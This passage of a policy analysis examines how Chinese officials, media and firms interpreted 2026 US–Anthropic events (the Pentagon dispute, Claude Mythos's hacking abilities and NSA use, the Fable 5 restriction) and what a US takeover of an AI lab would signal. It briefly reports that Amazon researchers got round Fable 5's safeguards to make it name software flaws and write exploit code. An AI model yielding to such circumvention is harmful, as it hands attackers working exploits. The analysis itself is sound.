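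Sun Chenghao, who heads the US-Europe programme at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, said that punishing firms for keeping safety limits encourages the industry to put contracts first (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*). Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan warned in the same article that forced militarization could blur the line between commercial and military technology. Neither man said he was surprised, but both assumed that American companies had some freedom to lose, and Jiang's warning would make little sense if he thought the line had already disappeared.

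Yang wrote the article for China Daily, a state-run newspaper aimed mostly at foreigners. Its editors had reason to print criticism of the Pentagon and would probably have been less interested in an expert who thought the demand was reasonable. Sun's comments are still of some use because he gave a reason that readers could check. Within ten weeks the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies.

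### Propaganda: American disorder

The Paper, a state-affiliated news site, described the dispute as a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington. It noted that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. An outlet in the Atlantic Council's survey wrote of "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". Rosen saw the same themes in state-affiliated commentary, along with the claim that China gains an advantage from combining its civilian and military research.

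Another Guancha column, Guanxin, concentrated on the copying accusations. The columnist argued that Anthropic had trained its models on internet data without permission and was now behaving like a thief who shouts "thief". The columnist also saw Anthropic's ability to trace Chinese users as a reason to choose open models, which customers can run on their own machines. Many readers probably enjoyed seeing the company in trouble, but that is almost no evidence of what they expected from the Pentagon.

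Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, published two essays on the dispute in April. *AI Crossroads* (Wang, 2026), by a programme officer at the Shanghai Institute of American Studies, presents the case as evidence of "technological hegemony", in which the American state binds private innovation to its own power. *The fight to control AI* (Alvarez, 2026) contrasts American coercion with China's "more disciplined" position. It relies on official Chinese statements for this contrast and does not discuss whether a Chinese company could refuse China's armed forces.

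Propaganda may still reveal what its writers assume. Alvarez wrote that governments might try to force AI companies to "become extensions of state power", which implies that American labs were not yet that. Wang described a company defending its ethical limits against political pressure. A writer certain that Anthropic already belonged to the American security apparatus would have had trouble making either argument.

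The claim that Washington is in chaos is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the state always wins. If the state was always going to win, a ministry's quarrel with a supplier hardly shows that the system is unstable. Chinese outlets could use both claims because each reflects badly on the United States. The Atlantic Council thinks the commentary shows how the political apparatus wants Chinese audiences to understand the dispute, which makes it a poor guide to what officials tell each other.

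### What was left to learn about the military

Beijing has already learned a great deal about the military role of American AI, much of it from the dispute. Rosen calls the public quarrel a "significant intelligence dividend" for America's competitors. Anyone can read in Lin's ruling that Anthropic holds a top-secret facility clearance, that its terms permitted offensive cyber operations, and that it cannot switch off a model the military has installed.

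Fudan's scholars kept collecting public information after the dispute. CGAIG's *Drawing the Line*, published in June 2026, reports that the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The centre cites an American official's statement that US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days using Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir. It also notes that Google's reported contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The centre argues that the Pentagon, by buying from several companies at once, weakens any single company's ability to enforce limits.

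A Chinese official who followed this work could already conclude that the US military uses frontier AI in war and wants as few restrictions as possible, so a takeover would add almost nothing on that point. It could reveal more about what the military wants beyond access to finished models, because the Pentagon can already buy that access. If the Pentagon seized a lab anyway, Beijing would have to consider purposes that ordinary contracts serve badly, such as directing what the lab trains next, making its research secret or denying its best models to everyone else. Any of these would suggest a more ambitious military programme than the current agreements do.

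The dispute also gave Beijing a reason to doubt that conclusion. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a federal judge found that officials wanted to make an example of it. If the same administration later seized Anthropic, Chinese officials could attribute the seizure to a grudge and infer less from it about US military plans. A grudge would be a less plausible explanation if Washington seized a lab that had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

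### A refusal that held

So far the dispute has also supported the opposite of the lesson TMTPost drew. Anthropic refused, kept its two limits and won in one of two courts. The Pentagon found other suppliers, so the state largely got what it wanted from the industry, but not from Anthropic.

Chinese state media reported the court rulings. Wang and Alvarez both described the March injunction. In August, Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reported without comment that Lin had found Hegseth's action "arbitrary and capricious". These reports were all in English for foreign readers, so they don't show how widely the news spread in China. Chinese officials who follow the United States would have known about the rulings in any case.

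Beijing should not conclude that US courts would prevent a takeover. Judge Lin stopped the government from punishing a company for its opinions. She did not have to decide whether the government could force the company to work for it, because Hegseth had dropped that threat. The appeals judges in Washington were far more willing to defer to the Pentagon, particularly while the country was at war. A cautious Chinese analyst would conclude that an American lab can refuse the military and survive, though with considerable harm to itself, as long as the government has other suppliers and does not try very hard to compel it.

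A completed takeover would overturn that conclusion. Mao's remark in March was about what Washington asks of technology companies, which Beijing seems to have had few doubts about. It had more reason to doubt whether Washington could force a lab that refused. Officials threatened compulsion in 2026 and then chose a ban, so Beijing would also want to know what had changed since. If the president acted alone and ignored the courts, Beijing would learn more about the presidency than about AI. If Congress passed a law for the purpose, Beijing would learn that both parties considered control of the lab worth the drawbacks.

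## Claude Mythos, the NSA and the restriction of Fable 5

In April 2026, while fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in much of the world's important software. By June American spies were reportedly using it, and the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. Although the company's ownership did not change, the Chinese reaction was much stronger than it had been to the Pentagon dispute, and it came from higher up.

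### What Mythos could do

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker in. Until recently, few people had the skill to find such a flaw and turn it into a working attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

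Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and needed better safeguards against misuse before it could release models of this class widely. It gave Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations.

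In the April announcement, Anthropic also listed China among the states behind past cyberattacks and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It called those abilities another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

Companies have an interest in exaggerating what their products can do, but outsiders could check some of these claims. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms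 carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Chinese engineers could check some of Anthropic's claims themselves. The code of Linux and OpenBSD is public, so anyone can study the fixes. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would later let outsiders confirm that it had known the details in April.

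### What is known about the NSA's use of Mythos

In early June the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

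Reports are less clear about what the NSA has done with the model. The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran but, according to Tom's Hardware, did not know whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with active operations. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether the agency has used the model in live operations at all. The Cairo Review instead describes the reports as saying that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. None of these accounts identifies a Chinese network that the NSA has broken into with Mythos.

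Chinese officials knew that the NSA spies on China before the Financial Times reported it. In March the foreign ministry's spokeswoman had already answered a question about American plans to probe Chinese power grids with AI. Anthropic's involvement was more surprising, because its engineers were working inside a Pentagon agency while the Pentagon still listed the company as a supply chain risk. Hacking foreign networks did not breach either of the two limits that Anthropic had kept in its dispute with the Pentagon. But anyone in Beijing who had taken the company's refusal in February as a sign of distance from the security services would have had to reconsider. The reports also suggested that American spies could get a frontier model and its makers' help without the government taking over the lab.

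### The restriction of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

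The government's reasons are disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

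FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on China, gives another reason for the restriction. It says Anthropic released Fable without submitting it to the voluntary testing period in the June executive order. Anthropic says it spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government before the launch. Both statements could be true if the tests took place outside the new procedure. The Cairo Review also raises the possibility that classified information showed Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but thinks this is unlikely to have been the main reason.

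The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) called this "a reset of sorts" in the company's relationship with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes a grudge against Anthropic less likely to explain the whole episode.

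For 18 days the government had the final say over who could use two of Anthropic's models, against the company's wishes. This resembles a takeover, but it was temporary, and Anthropic still decided what its researchers worked on and what it trained next.

The order is hard to interpret as evidence about China because it applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. Chinese engineers could also test Kimi on the tasks in Amazon's report, once they knew what those were. If Anthropic's account is right, they would find that Washington had restricted an ability China already had. They might then conclude that American officials had misjudged the danger or had some other reason for the order.

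### Chen Yixin's essay

The most authoritative Chinese response came on 13 September in an essay on the risks of AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence service. It appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now quickly find many flaws, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex operations. He thought this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

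Chen began with the danger that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and turn people against the political system, not with the danger of hacking. *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a translation blog, explains the ministry's worry that AI can produce persuasive, human-sounding text cheaply enough to threaten the Party's hold on power. Chen's list of six risks also included espionage and the effects of AI on military operations. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that his essay does not mention human extinction.

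The head of an intelligence service has an incentive to exaggerate foreign threats, but the official line did not require Chen to name two American products. Chen named them anyway, which is good evidence that someone senior enough to count as Beijing had noticed these models.

Chen did not accuse the United States of using either model against China, although the reports about the NSA were three months old and his ministry is responsible for catching foreign spies. He may have had no evidence, or he may have wanted to conceal what his ministry knew or avoid a quarrel shortly before Xi and Trump were due to meet. His silence is therefore weak evidence of whether he believed the reports.

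He was more direct about American policy, warning that countries that lead in AI may cite national security to justify technology controls, monopolize industry standards and build closed systems. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, connects this warning with Xi's objection in July to stretching the idea of national security. An official who thinks that way would be slow to believe that the US took over a lab for safety reasons, even if it were true.

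### Security firms, universities and export controls

Chinese companies had reacted months before Chen did. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security firm 360, compared Mythos to an atomic weapon for the digital age and said China needed its own equivalent models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes products Chinese firms unveiled around the same time, including an AI agent called TuLongFeng that looks for flaws and simulates attacks, and a system called YiTianZhen that detects and blocks attacks. Technology firms and state-backed bodies also set up an alliance, Rock Shield, to make Chinese software platforms work together.

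Xidian University formed a training partnership that includes eight universities and the companies Huawei, QiAnXin and Alibaba. The partners opened a range where students and professionals can practise attacking and defending networks. A research team at Xidian also released an AI model for cryptography work.

Mythos probably caused less of this than ChinaTechNews suggests by presenting it all as a synchronized response to the military use of Western AI. Universities rarely arrange a partnership of this size in two months, and China would have wanted more security specialists anyway. Zhou sells security products, so he gains if his customers are frightened. He used Mythos as a new argument for something he already wanted, much as the space scientist Ren Xinmin had used Reagan's missile defence plan. The argument could still be correct, and others seem to have accepted it. FDD reports that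 state-aligned security firms called for "Mythos-class" Chinese models and that the AI company Z.ai has released products with similar abilities.

The government also began to consider restrictions. On 7 July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other firms to discuss export controls on Chinese models. According to FDD's summary, weaker models would need a simple licence, while the most capable would face closer control and monitoring. The ministry was also considering tougher criminal penalties for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Controls on open models would be hard to enforce, because anyone can copy a model once its weights are public.

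FDD describes the proposal as mirroring the American restriction of Fable 5. The timing fits, since the ministry's talks became public less than four weeks after the order. But China had already expanded its export controls in June and was investigating whether the start-up Manus had broken them. The ministry may have wanted to protect Chinese technology whatever Washington did. If it did copy the Americans, it learned about policy rather than American intentions: the Fable 5 order showed that a government could treat a finished commercial model as a controlled export.

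*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, August 2026) said that Chinese officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. Outsiders can't easily check an account of private fears, but Chen said much the same in public a month later.

### Refusing to slow down

The day before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading labs to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI broadly agreed. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and proposed further measures to hold China back.

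Chinese state media rejected the article. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reprinted from the nationalist Global Times, quotes an expert who called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless". Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports this rejection alongside Chen's warning that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability.

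Beijing could consistently believe both things. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a pause that would keep it there, particularly from someone who also wants to restrict its access to technology. The refusal therefore reveals little about how dangerous Chinese leaders think advanced AI is. Trump did not want a slowdown either. Asked about the labs' proposal, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

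The news agency AFP asked specialists how Beijing's thinking had changed. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says the government still sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. But he thinks jumps in capability, the automation of AI development and incidents that served as "warning shots" have made it a higher priority. As an example of a vulnerability, AFP cites a computer worm that a small team in California built with AI. The team said the worm could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, an app widely used in China for messages and payments.

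Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund in the United States, told AFP that AI agents hacking without human oversight would rank very high among the Chinese government's concerns. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought the two governments were coming to share a more realistic view of the risks. He added that China feared "security" would become a tool for restricting its development. None of the three speaks for the leadership, but their accounts fit Chen's essay. Mythos seems to have made AI a more urgent security problem for Beijing without persuading it that AGI is close.

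### Anger inside the Chinese labs

Many Chinese AI researchers follow American work closely and used to feel they had much in common with their American counterparts. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this feeling is changing. Its main example is a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. Liu expected AI to match him at this work within six months to a year. He kept going because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped.

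In a post on 13 September, Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely, and that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely. Several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically, and most of the online comments Zhang describes supported Liu. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor made him remove it.

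One popular post and its comments can't show what most Chinese researchers think, and the most outraged readers may have been the most likely to comment. Amodei's article was published the day before, which suggests it was at least as important a cause as Mythos. Anthropic had also irritated Chinese readers earlier in the year. In May it published a policy paper that urged Washington to slow China's AI development. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked that paper.

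Still, Liu feared that a few technology firms would control the best AI and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He did not present Anthropic as a front for the American government. Zhang finds that political analysts in Beijing are more inclined to suspect a coordinated plot against China. A takeover would confirm what those analysts already think, but Liu would have to start worrying about the government as the owner.

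### Capability compared with legal control

China's official reaction to the Pentagon dispute was mainly remarks by two spokespeople, neither of whom mentioned Anthropic's refusal. After Mythos, a minister named the model in print, firms announced rival products, and the commerce ministry reportedly discussed new controls. On this evidence, showing what a model can do affects China more than a legal fight over who controls it.

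The comparison is not a fair test, however. Chen had five months to respond to Mythos, whereas the commentary on the Pentagon dispute comes mostly from its first weeks. Mythos also threatened Chinese companies directly, which the contract dispute in Washington did not. Once such a model existed, those companies had to look for flaws in their software even if they had expected one all along, so some of the activity reflects new urgency rather than new beliefs.

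Mythos probably did change some beliefs about the technology. The AI Security Institute notes that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. A Chinese official who had dismissed American claims about AI as hype now had evidence, some of it open to inspection, that one of those claims was true. Like Hiroshima, though on a far smaller scale, Mythos showed that a technology worked. But a model can be excellent at finding software flaws without being close to AGI, and Mythos gave Beijing little information about when American officials expected AGI.

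Legal control revealed more about the American state. The Pentagon dispute had not settled whether Washington could force a lab to do anything. In June Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong and withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Beijing could learn from this that the government can almost immediately stop a lab from supplying a model, but not whether it can make a lab build one, which is much harder because researchers can leave.

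A good objection to separating capability from control in this way is that most people in China never used Mythos, Anthropic's best product, and judged it partly by the company's refusal to sell it. Because Anthropic gave up sales, its claims about the danger were more believable than an ordinary advertisement. Flerov reasoned similarly in 1942, when he noticed that physicists had stopped publishing certain papers and inferred a bomb project.

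Chinese commentary supports the objection. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) complains at length about who received the model. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign specialists link to Chen's ministry. He calls the trusted users, who he says include the American and British governments, an "exclusive AI club" that shuts out most countries, and concludes that China urgently needs technology it controls. ChinaTechNews likewise attributes the alarm among Chinese defence planners to Anthropic's decision to restrict access.

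But Li published his essay on 4 June, eight days before the Fable 5 order, so he was reacting mostly to Anthropic's choices. He criticizes Washington for letting a few technology companies decide how to develop AI and who may use it. The objection is therefore strong for Anthropic's handling of Mythos but weaker for the government's. Officials could have added to the evidence in June by restricting something that only an American model could do. By Anthropic's account, they restricted Fable 5 over flaws that Kimi could also find, and they gave way within three weeks. A Chinese analyst who remembered this would want to see some sign of a new capability before treating a sudden takeover as proof of one.

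## Federal AI programmes, equity proposals and the September 2026 accord

The Fable 5 order was unusual because the government compelled a lab to act. Since late 2024 Washington has mostly built closer ties with the labs through money, invitations and voluntary promises. Beijing would compare a takeover with these earlier steps, none of which gives the government the final say over a lab. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel Washington might use to explain a takeover, though Beijing would have several reasons to doubt the explanation.

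### Two comparisons with the Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

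The commission's "Manhattan Project" proposal called for paying private companies and giving their orders priority, not for taking them over. In the original Manhattan Project, the army was in charge and the government owned the main plants. The recommendation was not binding and required almost nothing from Washington. Beijing could see from it that racing to AGI had support in Washington. But the commission's job is to look for security risks in the relationship with China, so its members might have recommended a race even without a firm view of when AGI would arrive.

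A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he also compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and running AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

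These deadlines applied to the department, not the labs. In December 2025 the department announced agreements to collaborate with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and about $320 million of investments. The private Stargate project, by comparison, planned to spend $500 billion over four years. Chinese officials had little reason to see the Genesis Mission as a crash programme for AGI, since its stated purpose was scientific research and China was about to spend heavily on the same purpose under AI Plus. Because Trump compared a programme of this size to the Manhattan Project, the comparison will be weaker evidence of alarm the next time an American official makes it.

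### Testing models before release

Under the executive order of June 2026, labs may give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Officials test the model against classified benchmarks and keep the results confidential. Trump rejected a licensing system in favour of this arrangement. According to The Cairo Review, the administration withdrew a first version of the order in late May because of internal disagreements, then issued a slightly modified one.

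The order did not require labs to take part, and the government had to do little beyond testing. In practice, labs may have less choice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and regular consultation before big launches. The restriction of Fable 5 in the same month gave them reason to think so, particularly if Anthropic had skipped the new procedure, as FDD says it did.

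The order lets officials test unreleased models, so Beijing would have more reason to take their alarm seriously if a takeover followed. A takeover would also be harder to explain as an attempt to learn what the labs were building, since officials could already find that out.

Beijing has also had some warning that Washington is considering stronger measures. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning. A draft bill is not binding, but a Chinese analyst who had read it would be a little less surprised by a takeover.

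### Federal shareholdings

In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly talking to OpenAI and other large labs about taking stakes in them before they went public. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that Trump supported the idea, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted ordinary citizens to share in the wealth AI might create. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas. The government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel.

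Buying a minority stake with the owners' consent would not be a takeover, and the talks were not binding. The shares could cost Washington far more than the Genesis Mission, but the government could later sell them, perhaps at a profit. The purchase would therefore be weak evidence that officials expected decisive AI soon, since any investor who thought the shares were cheap might buy them too.

China was doing something similar. Its national AI fund, which started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek. Angela Zhang thinks the fund's aim is to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese AI industry, for example by making its models run well on Huawei's chips. Chinese officials who are used to investing for this purpose might assume that Washington also wanted to influence what a lab builds, even though Trump talked about sharing the wealth.

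She worries about a different effect in America. A government that owns shares in a lab may hesitate to act against it over safety or competition, because it would lose money, and the lab may become too big to fail. If a takeover followed, Beijing would find it harder to tell whether Washington was so alarmed that it was willing to put its own investment at risk or was just rescuing that investment.

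### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary response to concerns about the technology. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

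The companies promised the president that they would meet these deadlines, but no law requires them to. They also have to hire the staff and the auditors, so the accord costs Washington very little. If senior officials had expected decisive AI within months, they would probably have wanted more than this. But Trump dislikes regulating the industry and might have preferred a voluntary accord even if he shared the labs' shortest timelines.

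It is unclear how Beijing interpreted the accord, the commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission, the June order or the talks on shareholdings. Paul Triolo's impressions from Shanghai and the other accounts of Chinese thinking in 2026 are mostly about AI itself, not these American measures. The Cairo Review predicts that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an advantage to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between a US lab and the government as evidence of containment. The prediction comes from an outside analyst and does not distinguish between a shareholding and a safety test.

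Chinese officials have said more about American AI diplomacy. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning of the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to Yicai, she replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" small circles. She was complaining about being left out, and her reply gives little idea of what the ministry thinks of US government ties with the labs.

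### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The US and China had discussed a dialogue on frontier AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier He Lifeng held that dialogue in New York in September, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade-talks mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

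Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Afterwards each government announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due no later than November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's State Council kept calling it AI.

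Neither government has said much about how the channel would work. The White House did not define an incident, although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

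Trump ruled out closer cooperation two days after the summit. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He also compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to global warming and other things he called hoaxes. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

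These remarks did not cancel the agreement. Two governments can warn each other about a dangerous model without sharing research or accepting common rules, and Beijing treated the dialogue as ongoing. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue it and linked it to a stable relationship between the two countries, according to Xinhua. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao referred the reporter to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reports.

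It is uncertain whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. Officials may have met separately without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

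Bessent reported the main result on AI, which was that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua mentions only Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. At the same summit, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

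### Explaining a takeover to Beijing

Washington could use the channel to explain some takeovers more naturally than others. If the government seized a lab because a model had escaped its developers' control or a third country had stolen it, officials could report both the serious incident and the takeover in the same message. A takeover after a contract dispute would involve no such incident. Washington could still send a message about it, but the channel would have little advantage over an ambassador.

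Officials in Beijing would also have to take the message seriously. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI talks have so far gone through Bessent and He, who handle economic relations. A warning about a seized lab would matter most to China's armed forces and Chen Yixin's Ministry of State Security, and they might trust their own spies more than a message from the US Treasury.

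Even if the right people read the message, it might not contain enough to convince them. Washington would want to say that it had acted for safety, not against China. It would say the same if it had seized the lab to gain a military advantage, so the statement alone would not show Beijing which motive was real. To make the claim believable, officials would have to describe what the model had done and how they had found out, which might help Chinese developers copy it or show them where American security was weak. When the government restricted Fable 5, it gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern, and it would probably be even less willing to give such details to Beijing.

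Trump's statements would make a safety explanation harder to believe. He has said that calls to slow down are an attempt to stop American progress. If he seized a lab over a danger he had dismissed as a hoax, he would need to explain what had changed his mind. Some Chinese officials might conclude that he had seen frightening new evidence, but those who already distrusted him would more readily believe that safety was a pretext.

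Xi and Chen have both objected to countries using national security to justify technology controls, so they would probably be suspicious if Washington gave that reason for seizing an AI lab. Washington's other actions would not ease that suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access to chips, which analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected to test a fragile détente. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but also that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

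Beijing could still give some weight to Washington's explanation of a takeover. Trager's argument about diplomatic threats suggests that a statement can be informative if the sender would suffer for it later. If Beijing caught Washington lying about the reason, it would have no reason to believe the next alert, which might concern a model that was attacking both countries. Losing Beijing's trust would hurt Washington more if the governments had already exchanged several accurate warnings and come to rely on them. In December 2026 they have no such public record, so Washington would have little to lose by misleading Beijing.

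The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described might help more than the channel itself. If both governments used similar tests, American officials could say which test the model had failed without handing it over. Chinese experts could then run the same test on their own best models. Any early signs of the same danger would support the American explanation, although a model several months behind might show none.

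Washington would also have to decide when to send its message. If it warned Beijing in advance, the news could leak, and the lab's owners might sue or its researchers might leave before officials had secured the models. It would therefore probably wait until the takeover was public. By then Chinese leaders would have seen the news reports and perhaps heard from their own intelligence services, and some would already have decided what the takeover meant.

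## What a takeover would add to Beijing's beliefs

Suppose the US government announces in 2027 that it has taken control of one leading AI lab. Officials cite national security but give no details, and the other labs stay in private hands. Few people have written about what Beijing would learn from this. Most of the relevant work is about a larger step, merging American AI development into a single national project. It also deals more with what China would do than with what China would come to believe.

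### Published arguments about a national project

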